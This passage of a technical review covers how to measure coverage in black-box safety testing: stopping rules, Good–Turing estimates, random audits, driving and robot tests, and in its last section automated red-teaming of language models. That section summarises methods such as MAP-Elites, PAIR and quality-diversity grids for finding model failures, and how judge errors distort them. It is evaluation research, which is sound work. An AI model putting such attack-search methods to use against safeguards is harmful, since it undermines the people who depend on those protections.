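| Four components, 100 inputs | 1 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

On the first three systems, L-BFGS-B left a mode unlearned in 59 of 60 runs, including at least 14 in which it had sampled every mode. AK-MCS, plain swarm search and a genetic algorithm together left a mode unlearned in only 9 of 180 runs. Yeh suggests that most of L-BFGS-B's ten climbs end at the same dominant failure point. The problem mostly disappeared when L-BFGS-B chose four or eight tests at once, because the rule for choosing a batch spreads the tests out.

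Across all methods and the four systems, 198 of 1,660 runs ended with an unlearned mode, and all 198 underestimated the failure probability. This is partly because the failure probability is the sum over the modes, and every unlearned mode had an estimate below half its true value. Overestimates for the learned modes could have made up the difference, but their combined estimate never exceeded their true total by more than 6.5% in any run. In the worst run on the 20-input system, the estimate was 6% of the true failure probability. Four runs on the 100-input system predicted no failures.

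The stopping rule adds up the model's probability of misclassifying each sampled input and divides the sum by the number of inputs the model predicts will fail. A search may stop when this ratio is at most 0.02 in two consecutive rounds. Of the 198 runs, 17 met the rule, and their estimates were between 38% and 89% of the true failure probability. The other 181 used up their budget first. A run can meet the rule even when the model hasn't learned a failure mode, because the model confidently predicts that the mode's inputs are safe, so they add almost nothing to the sum.

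The rule was still informative. Of the 487 runs it accepted, 17 (about 3.5%) had an unlearned mode, compared with 15% of the runs that used up their budget. But 13 of these 17 failures came from pool methods, which Yeh otherwise recommends, so a better inner optimiser doesn't remove the need for an independent check.

Yeh fixed the hypotheses and tests before the main experiments, in an internal record rather than a public registry. The comparison of missed modes was part of that plan, but Yeh chose the definition of "learned" after seeing pilot runs of L-BFGS-B, the optimiser that definition counts against most. A looser definition, which accepts values from a third to three times the true value, changed almost nothing. The results on the 198 runs and the 17 acceptances are exploratory, and Yeh added the 100-input system after seeing the earlier results. All four systems have known modes,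 so it is still an open question how often searches leave modes unlearned in real engineering systems.

A search can also miss much of the failing area when there appears to be only one main failure point. In another exploratory experiment, on a truss with 23 bars, three inner optimisers concentrated their tests close to the most likely failure. Their median estimates were 31%, 73% and 92% of the true failure probability, while AK-MCS, which spread its tests out, came within about 1% of the true value. The three optimisers maximised their acquisition function well, but tests at its maximum gave little information about the rest of the failing area.

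### A stopping rule with a stated confidence

Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, give a rule that comes with a probability of being right. (The δ in their title is that probability, not a danger threshold.) The rule works on a finite list of candidates and allows a narrow margin of width ε around the threshold. The model puts each candidate in the most probable of three classes: above the threshold, below it, or within the margin. Let r(x) be the probability that this choice is wrong. The chance of at least one wrong choice anywhere is at most the sum of r(x) over all the candidates, so the search stops when

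sum of r(x) ≤ 0.01

for a confidence of 99%. With 400 candidates, the average r(x) must be below 1 in 40,000.

The same argument gives a lower limit on the F-score, here the version that weights recall and precision equally:

F ≥ 2H / (2H + U),

where H is the number of candidates placed above the threshold and U the number placed within the margin. If H is 30 and U is 6, the F-score is at least 60/66, or 0.91, with the stated confidence.

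These probabilities all come from the Gaussian process. In the two-peak example with a standard deviation of 0.6, even 400 unexplored candidates would add only about 0.0001 to the sum. Once the search had settled the candidates around the known region, it could stop with 99% confidence. If it left no candidates within the margin, the formula would give a guaranteed F-score of 1, but the true value would be 0.67.

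Ishibashi and colleagues reduce this risk in their experiments by setting the prior mean equal to the threshold. An unexplored candidate is then equally likely to be above or below it, so the search cannot stop until it has tested within roughly a length scale of every candidate. This makes the rule safer but requires much of the testing that a grid would, and the search can still miss a region if the length scale is too long.

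Ishibashi and colleagues tested their stopping rule on three functions, each with 400 candidates, and on measurements of two silicon ingots. It stopped after the F-score had levelled off. A simpler rule, which stops once every candidate is classified, often failed to stop because noise made candidates close to the threshold impossible to classify. A third rule, which stops when simulated F-scores exceed 0.95, sometimes stopped when the true F-score was below 0.95. Ishibashi and colleagues describe their rule as conservative and leave continuous spaces and problems with many inputs to future work.

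### What a certificate requires

A tester who does not trust the surrogate can instead use a known limit L on the slope of f. Bachoc and colleagues studied what this approach requires in optimisation. A *certified* algorithm returns its best input and a number ξ, and guarantees that the true maximum is at most ξ above that input's score. The guarantee must hold for every function with the same slope limit, because f could be any of them. Bachoc and colleagues mention nuclear engineering, where a safety authority may require a proven limit on the worst-case value of a reactivity measure.

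If f is constant, the first evaluation already finds a maximum. To certify this to within ε, the algorithm needs about (L/ε)^d evaluations in d dimensions, since a bump higher than ε could be hiding in any gap. For a general function, Bachoc and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations is, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the integral over the whole space of

1 / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d.

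Inputs with scores near the maximum add much more to this integral than low-scoring inputs do, so the algorithm must cover all the near-maximum inputs with closely spaced tests. The proof applies the needle argument to these inputs. Even an algorithm designed with full knowledge of f cannot certify the maximum with fewer evaluations.

Certifying that no dangerous region lies outside a map works the same way, with the threshold in place of the maximum. With the same slope limit of 29, threshold of 18 and square of area 400, the tester needs at least 330 evaluations to rule out a dangerous region in the square if every score is 0. If every score is 17, each evaluation covers a radius 18 times smaller, so the tester needs at least 107,000. Both systems are completely safe, but the second takes 18², or 324, times as many evaluations to certify. In five dimensions the ratio would be 18⁵, or about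 1.9 million.

### Good–Turing estimates

Random testing allows a different kind of statement, which needs neither a surrogate nor a slope limit. Suppose that a tester makes n independent random runs and sorts them into classes, with one class for safe runs and one for each region or kind of failure. If n₁ classes have turned up exactly once, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next run belongs to an unseen class is

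n₁ / n.

For example, if 1,000 runs include 12 failures of one kind, 5 of a second, and one each of a third and a fourth, the estimate is 2/1,000, or 0.2%.

This works because n₁/n has almost the same expected value as the total probability of the unseen classes. A class with probability p stays unseen for n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of the unseen classes is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all classes. A class turns up exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of n₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all classes, which is slightly larger.

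Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the estimate to decide when to release software. They treat each bug report as a random draw from the population of users, so one defect on the sign-in screen counts for more than ten in an obscure menu. Their "upper bound" holds only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of samples, rising to 57% with 50 reports.

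The estimate can also be zero when a region has been missed. On the Hölder table function at a threshold of 18, 1,500 random points hit each corner region about 1.5 times on average. In about 16% of such samples, at least one region has no hits and no region has exactly one, so the estimate is zero. According to *NOVA* (2026), the error of the estimate is of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. For 1,500 runs, n^(−1/2) is about 0.026, much larger than the 0.001 probability that a random point lands in a given corner region.

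Software testers use the estimate for *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. If no failure has occurred yet, they count parts of the code as classes. The chance of reaching new code is then an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug, provided that they treat each bug as new behaviour. Lee and Böhme (2025) point out in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that one run can reach many new parts of the code, which inflates the count. In their example, the hundredth run raises the estimated probability from 0.04 to an impossible 10.21. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such part, which gives 0.03. On real programs, this reduced the median error to about a fifth.

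These methods assume that every run comes from the same distribution, but many fuzzers adapt to what they find. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) notes that the chance of discovering a given error then increases during the campaign. *STADS* (2018) reports that the resulting bias shrinks as discoveries slow down. Searches such as LAMBDA and AK-MCS may never reach that stage, because their budgets are thousands of runs at most.

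### An audit with fresh random points

The simplest independent check is to stop the search, fix the map, and test M new points drawn uniformly at random from the inputs that the map marks as safe. Suppose that a share q of this audited space is in fact dangerous. As with random search, all M points miss that share with a probability of about e^(−qM). This falls to 5% when qM is 3, so if the audit finds no danger, the tester can say with 95% confidence that

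q ≤ 3/M.

Medical researchers know this as the *rule of three* and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and adds that the reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Suppose a search of the Hölder table function has mapped three corner regions perfectly and missed the fourth. The mapped regions have a total area of about 1.18, and the missed one fills 0.098% of the audited space. If no audit point is dangerous, the limit on q also gives a lower limit on recall, because the tester knows the mapped area.

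| Fresh points M | Missed area at most | Recall at least | Chance that the audit finds no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.0 | 0.23 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 3,000 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.006% |

An audit of 300 points would usually miss the fourth region, but its upper limit on the missed area would still be correct, because that limit is ten times the region's area. With 3,000 points, the tester would probably find the region. Running 3,000 evaluations would take ten hours in the driving test. LAMBDA needed half as many to reach an F2 score of 0.95 on the Hölder table function.

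If one of the M points is dangerous, the limit rises to about 4.7/M, and the tester can add the finding to the map. The corrected map needs a new audit with new points. A tester who repeats this until an audit finds nothing no longer has 95% confidence in the result, because each audit has its own chance of missing a danger.

The evaluations from the search cannot replace the fresh points, because the formula holds only if every point has the same chance q of landing in a missed region. If a search uses 3,000 evaluations on the edges of one corner region, none of them can land in the opposite corner, however large the dangerous area there is. Even points from a purely random search cannot be used to check the map built from them. Linear interpolation marks every recorded dangerous input as dangerous, so the recorded inputs outside the marked area are always safe.

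The limit 3/M does not depend on the number of inputs, which is a great advantage over a grid. However, the width of a region that fits within the limit does change with the number of inputs. In a square of side 20, a disc covering 0.1% of the area has a radius of 0.36, while in a five-dimensional box with the same side, a ball filling 0.1% of the volume has a radius of 3.6.

A small missed region can also matter a great deal in use. If both inputs are normally distributed around the centre of the square with a standard deviation of 1, a disc at the centre that fills 0.1% of the area contains about 6% of the inputs that occur. A tester who cares about frequency should draw the audit points from the density p(x). The limit of 3/M then applies to the probability that an input in use is dangerous, given that the map marks it as safe. Lowering this limit to one in a million would require three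 million audit runs.

Neither kind of audit limits how severe a missed failure can be. With a slope limit of 29, a missed region of area 0.4, away from the sides of the square, could contain a score as high as 28, while the worst score in the three mapped regions is 19.2. Without a slope limit, the score could be arbitrarily high.

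## Coverage in tests of vehicles, robots and language models

The Hölder table function takes two numbers as input, and its score for a given input is always the same and always correct. Tests of vehicles, robots and language models usually lack at least one of these properties, and some lack all three.

### Scores that vary between runs

If the score varies from run to run, the condition f(x) > δ can hold in one run and fail in the next. A tester can apply the threshold to the mean score, as Parashar and colleagues do, or to the failure rate. In the second case, an input is dangerous if

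P(score > δ at x) > q

for some tolerated rate q. A failure rate does not let good runs cancel out a rare bad one, but it takes many runs to measure. By the rule of three, a single input needs about 300 clean runs before the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time.

Repeating inputs leaves fewer runs for new ones. Suppose a region fills 0.1% of the space and each input in it fails on half its runs. If a tester runs 1,000 random inputs once each, the chance of seeing a failure is 39%. With 100 inputs run ten times each, it is 10%. Spreading the runs out first and repeating only the inputs that failed or came close to failing is therefore a better way to find regions.

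Language models' scores also vary, because the models normally choose their words partly at random. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 100 tries will pass a single test 99% of the time, but a million uses would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

### Learning to generate crashes

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) use no threshold on the mean or the failure rate. They simulated a car crossing a junction while a second car approached from one of four directions. The first car measured the second car's position and velocity 23 times per run with a noisy sensor, and each measurement had four errors. An input therefore consists of 92 errors and the starting state. A grid with only two values for each error would have about 5 × 10²⁷ points.

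The same errors can cause a crash in one run and not in another, because the second car's driving style and the first car's destination vary. Wang and colleagues therefore try to generate inputs with a frequency proportional to

p(x) × P(crash at x),

where p(x) is the probability density of the sensor errors. They use a *diffusion model*, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic sample in many small steps. Such models are best known for generating images.

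1. Draw sensor errors at random, simulate the runs, and record how close the cars came in each.
2. Train the model to produce errors that lead to a requested smallest distance.
3. Request smaller distances than most earlier runs had, and simulate the results.
4. Set a cut-off at the closest tenth of the new runs, and retrain the model on all runs so far that are within it.
5. Return to step 3 until the cut-off stops falling or reaches zero.

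The researchers ran random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks to find out what the true crashes look like. They compared the diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a normal distribution to the most dangerous runs. In this table, *coverage* is the share of crashes from the random simulations that have a generated crash close by.

| Second car comes from | Random runs | Crashes in random runs | Crash rate, diffusion model | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy |
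|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707 million | 1,028 | 21% | 0.80 | no crashes found |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 0.9% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 1.6% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The diffusion model helps most where crashes are rarest. Its crash rate is about 150,000 times that of random simulation for the southern approach, but only six times for the northern one. It also covers more than the cross-entropy method in every case, but in the western case more than half of the known crashes have no generated crash near them.

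The known crashes are also only a sample. A type of crash that makes up one in 1,000 crashes from the south has a 36% chance of being absent from the 1,028 known crashes. If it is absent, failing to find it would not lower the coverage figure.

### Steering a search with cells

*DiCriTest* uses a grid to decide where to test next. It divides the scenario space into box-shaped cells by cutting each parameter's range into intervals, and it records each cell's test count and failure rate. While recent tests fail often enough, it makes small changes to earlier scenarios, preferring scenarios whose outcome is most sensitive to such changes. When the recent failure rate drops below a set level, it moves to cells with no tests. Most of these are neighbours of the cells with the highest failure rates, and the rest can be anywhere.

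This second mode stops considering a cell after one test, so it can miss a small region inside the cell if that test is safe. Being a neighbour also means less as parameters are added, because a cell away from the edges has eight neighbours with two parameters and 59,048 with ten.

The evaluation budgets ranged from 100,000 tests for an aircraft collision-avoidance system to 600 for each of two driving systems. *DiCriTest* found 56% more critical scenarios on average than MDPFuzz, an earlier testing method, but the gain was 183% in one case and between 20% and 31% in the other four.

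The cell counts are more relevant to coverage. These are the results for the aircraft system, with the first two totals of critical scenarios calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Critical scenarios | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 358 | 303 |
| MDPFuzz | 799 | 98 |
| *DiCriTest* | 973 | 135 |

The printed formula counts every cell that contains a test, but in the discussion the figure describes how widely the critical scenarios are spread, and the numbers fit that reading. Random testing found about a third as many failures as *DiCriTest*, but they were spread over more than twice as many cells. Random testing also covered more cells in a navigation task with several agents (783 to 645), but fewer in a test of a two-legged walking robot (110 to 151).

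In the walking test, a scenario is a series of terrain types, each identified by a code number. The difference between two code numbers has no meaning, so the researchers did not calculate distances between scenarios. But the cells and their neighbours depend on the same code numbers, so this robot's cell count is also hard to interpret.

### Correcting a cheap test with a few expensive ones

When scenarios have no natural coordinates, a tester can encode each one as a list of numbers. Parashar and colleagues encode each recorded traffic scene as a list of 384 numbers. Their search chooses from a fixed collection of scenes, so it can't find a failure in a scene that nobody recorded.

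Their main concern is that a simulator differs from the system it represents, so a scenario can cause a failure in the simulator but not in reality, or the reverse. They therefore run many tests on a *proxy*, which is easier to test, and a few on the *target*, the system they want to know about. The four tasks use different proxies and targets.

| Task | Proxy | Target | Numbers per scenario | Target tests |
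|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a car's path (nuPlan) | Playback of recorded traffic | Simulation in which the car's actions affect what follows | 384 | 170 |
| Lifting a can with a robot arm (SIMPLER) | One simulator | A simulator with different visual conditions | 19 | 70 |
| Following speed commands (four-legged robot) | Simulation with another controller | The real robot | 3 | 30 |
| Detecting vehicles in images (KITTI) | Synthetic copies of the images | Real images | not stated | not stated |

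Only the third task involves tests on a physical machine.

The method first trains a surrogate on the target tests made so far. To estimate the target's score near a scenario x, it takes n nearby scenarios, for which it has both the surrogate's predictions and proxy scores, and k more with proxy scores only. The estimate is

average prediction for the n scenarios + β × (average proxy score of the k − average proxy score of the n).

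For example, suppose the average prediction is 0.5, and the average proxy score is 0.4 for the n scenarios and 0.6 for the other k. The n scenarios were apparently milder than usual for that neighbourhood, so with β = 0.5 the estimate rises to 0.6. The more closely the proxy and target scores vary together, the larger β is. If they are unrelated, β is zero and the proxy doesn't affect the estimate.

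Statisticians call this correction a *control variate*. It multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ² k/(n + k),

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy scores and the predictions. A correlation of 0.5 can remove at most a quarter of the variance, and one of 0.15 only about 2%. The correction also can't repair a surrogate that is wrong about a whole neighbourhood, because the formula uses its predictions in place of real target scores.

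#### The reward for new clusters

A second term is meant to spread the tests out. The method groups the scenarios already tested into clusters with K-means, then calculates the probability that a candidate belongs to each cluster or to a new one. The reward is the *mutual information* between the candidate's cluster and whether the test would extend the explored area, which is how much knowing one would reduce uncertainty about the other.

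Parashar and colleagues say that the term favours scenarios between clusters and scenarios far from all of them, but the printed formula only partly does this. Far from every cluster, the probability of a new cluster approaches 1, so almost no uncertainty is left to reduce and the reward falls to zero. With a single cluster, a candidate whose distance from the centre is three times the cluster's spread already has a 99% probability of being new. The reward is therefore greatest at a moderate distance. The search should expand outwards in steps, and it could take a long time to reach a dangerous region far from everything tested so far.

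In each round, the method keeps the candidate scenarios with the highest reward and discards any whose estimated score is below the threshold. It divides the rest into as many clusters as there are tests in the batch and tests the scenario nearest each cluster's centre.

#### Results

Parashar and colleagues report that their method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other active methods, but the gains in their tables are smaller. On nuPlan, 32% of their method's tests were failures, compared with 27% for BAMS, the next-best method, and 21% to 23% for random sampling. On the four-legged robot, the shares were 60% for their method and 50% for BAMS. The difference on the robot was clearer for severe failures, at 20% for their method and none for BAMS, but each method had only two repetitions.

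The proxy helped on KITTI but not on nuPlan. On nuPlan, where the correlation was about 0.15, the method found slightly more failures without the proxy (35%) than with it (32%). On KITTI, where the correlation was about 0.5, the proxy raised the share of failures from 14% to 24%. The researchers describe this as nearly 70% higher coverage of meaningful failure modes, but that figure is the increase in the number of failures. The diversity score of the failures hardly changed, from 0.79 to 0.78.

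They also removed parts of the method on KITTI to see what each one contributed.

| Version | Share of tests that failed | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Reward for new clusters only | 11% | 0.91 |
| No reward for new clusters | 30% | 0.60 |
| No reward and no clustering within batches | 32% | 0.48 |

The version with the highest diversity score found the fewest failures. A high score is good evidence that the search did not converge on one spot, as some rival methods did. But like other scores based on distances between pairs, it can be high when the failures form only a few tight clusters, and it doesn't measure how many regions the search missed.

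### Failures that belong to the test

The robot walked inside a square of cardboard boxes. When commanded to move at high speed, it came close to the boxes and its obstacle avoidance stopped it, so it no longer followed the command. The score correctly recorded a large error, but the error came from the size of the arena. In a larger arena, the dangerous region might shrink or disappear.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases from tests of driving software. Of 192 accidents produced by one test generator, the other vehicles caused 151. In another study, they caused all 1,109 accidents. If f counts every collision as a failure, the solution set includes collisions that no driver could have avoided, and mapping that set more accurately does not help the engineers. Testers can exclude from Ω any situation that has no safe solution, or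 change f to count only the collisions for which the tested car is responsible.

A pass can be just as uninformative. Suppose two cars approach a merging point at the same constant speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of it at once. They can collide only if their starting distances from the point differ by at most 10 metres. In every other test, the car being tested passes even if its software ignores the other car.

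Counting accidents can also overstate how varied they are. One method generated 330 scenarios, and 52 of them ended in accidents. Only four of the accidents were distinct, and the rest differed from them in objects that should not have affected the car's driving.

### The case against coverage criteria

Li and colleagues found that the usual assumption in testing, that a passed test gives information about related tests, often fails for driving software. They examined eight openly available autopilots in merging, lane-changing and two kinds of junction. Four were built from separate modules, and four used a single neural system from sensors to controls.

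Contrary to a common assumption, a car that passes a hard test may fail an easier one, for instance with the other vehicles further away. All four neural autopilots did this in one or two of the situations, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests. Among the modular autopilots, only Apollo did, in 3.9% of its lane changes. Some autopilots also passed a test but failed it when the whole scene was rotated on the map.

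Another assumption is that a car that completes a manoeuvre safely would also do so if it started from any point along the way. When Apollo brakes from 30 metres per second, it passes through 27.5. If it starts braking at 27.5, it needs 26 metres more than it needed from that point in the first run. Seven of the eight autopilots failed this check for braking, and all eight failed it for accelerating. Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are impossible at present, and recommend designing autopilots that meet both assumptions.

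These results count against worst-case testing more than against the coverage problem. If a car can fail an easy test after passing a hard one, the tester has to search the easy part of the space too, which coverage already requires. The coverage problem also treats each starting state as a separate input, so it doesn't rely on the second assumption. Choosing the inputs is the more serious difficulty. One autopilot merged safely ahead of an approaching car, but waited when the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first. A tester would probably leave both the second car and the direction of the map out of Ω.

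In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) extends the criticism to AI systems in general. Software testers can check that their tests have run every line or branch of a program, but Sifakis argues that AI systems have no comparable criterion. Manufacturers often cite the number of miles driven in simulation, but he considers this figure worthless without evidence that the simulation includes the variety of real roads, traffic and weather.

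Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, accept coverage as a goal but regard input diversity and the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate as weak evidence of safety. They would instead check which objects, relationships, changes of state and known hazards the tests have included, and would test close to the limits within which the system is supposed to be safe. This connects coverage to the purpose of the test, but a list of known hazards leaves out the ones nobody has thought of, and finding those is a major reason for a black-box search.

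### Red-teaming language models

Researchers have built several coverage functions for questions in ordinary language, although Sifakis finds such a function difficult to imagine. They built them for *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In automated red-teaming, a program writes the prompts and uses the results to write better ones.

*ProEval* (2026) comes closest to the formal problem. It treats the search as level set estimation and uses a Gaussian process to try to map all the inputs on which a model fails. *CART* (2026) tests broadly at first, then divides its budget between neglected risks and weaknesses it has already found. It found a higher failure rate than a fixed set of tests on every system where the researchers could compare the two, but testing one weakness many times can also raise the failure rate.

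To measure coverage, researchers have to decide when two failures are of the same kind. The simplest way is to group them by topic. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six categories of threat. With equal budgets on GPT-OSS-20B, its method found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 12 for human experts, 18 for fixed templates and 23 for an earlier automated method. The 47 covered all six categories, but six failures, one from each category, would have done so too.

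A finer definition of a kind of failure combines several attributes. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), each kind is a risk category paired with an attack style, so the same harmful topic counts again if the program reaches it with a different style. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) combines six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six length ranges into a grid of 216 cells. Its search filled 36 of them, or 17%.

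That search uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring prompt found in each cell and alters these prompts to make new ones. The first prompt to land in a cell fills it, even if the model refuses to answer. This matters in *Manifold of Failure* (2026), which compared MAP-Elites with PAIR, a method that refines prompts over several rounds, on a grid that works out to 625 cells.

| Method, on GPT-OSS-20B | Cells filled | Filled cells with a failure | Failing share of the whole grid |
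|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 395 | 73 | 12% |
| MAP-Elites | 227 | 146 | 23% |

PAIR has better coverage when measured by filled cells (63% against 36% for MAP-Elites), but MAP-Elites found twice as many cells with a failure. On another model, GPT-5-Mini, no method produced a score above 0.5, the level that counts as a failure here, even with 15,000 queries. A search could have filled the whole grid for that model without finding a failure.

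A third approach, used by ProbeLLM, represents each failure as a list of numbers and looks for clusters. The number of kinds of failure it finds depends on how finely the researcher clusters. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which studies descriptions of quality rather than failures, found that with fine clustering nearly every item formed its own cluster.

This makes the Good–Turing estimate hard to use here. It estimates the chance that the next failure is of a new kind as the share of failures so far whose kind has appeared only once. Suppose a search has sampled 100 failures. If it sorts them into six topics that each appear several times, the estimate is zero. If fine clustering puts 95 of them in clusters of their own, the estimate is 95%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) treats the choice of categories as central to applying the estimate to machine learning, and recommends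 categories that reflect differences in reliability.

#### Errors in the score

The risk score for a language model usually comes from another language model that judges the answers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used such a judge for familiar goals and automatic detectors for unfamiliar ones. It acknowledges that human evaluation would have been better, but says deciding whether some answers were really harmful requires specialist knowledge.

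Even a low error rate in the judge can badly distort a grid that keeps the highest score in each cell. Suppose a model is completely safe, the judge wrongly flags 5% of its answers, and a search spreads 15,000 queries evenly over 625 cells, or 24 per cell. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a cell is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%, so the grid would show failures in about 440 cells. Running the highest-scoring prompts again, with a different judge or a human, would remove many of these false alarms.

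#### What a filled grid leaves out

Finding a genuine failure in every cell of the grid would not show that the search had covered the space of failures. Each cell contains an enormous number of possible prompts, and one failure does not show how many of the other prompts in that cell fail, or whether they fail for the same reason. A cell may be empty because the search tried too few prompts there or because the combination of attributes is impossible.

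The grid also contains only the attributes its designers chose. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, for example, did not explicitly train or test its method in languages other than English. If a tester filled all 216 cells of the strategy, encoding and length grid in English, then added language as a fourth attribute covering English and 19 other languages, the grid would grow to 4,320 cells and the same failures would fill 5% of it.
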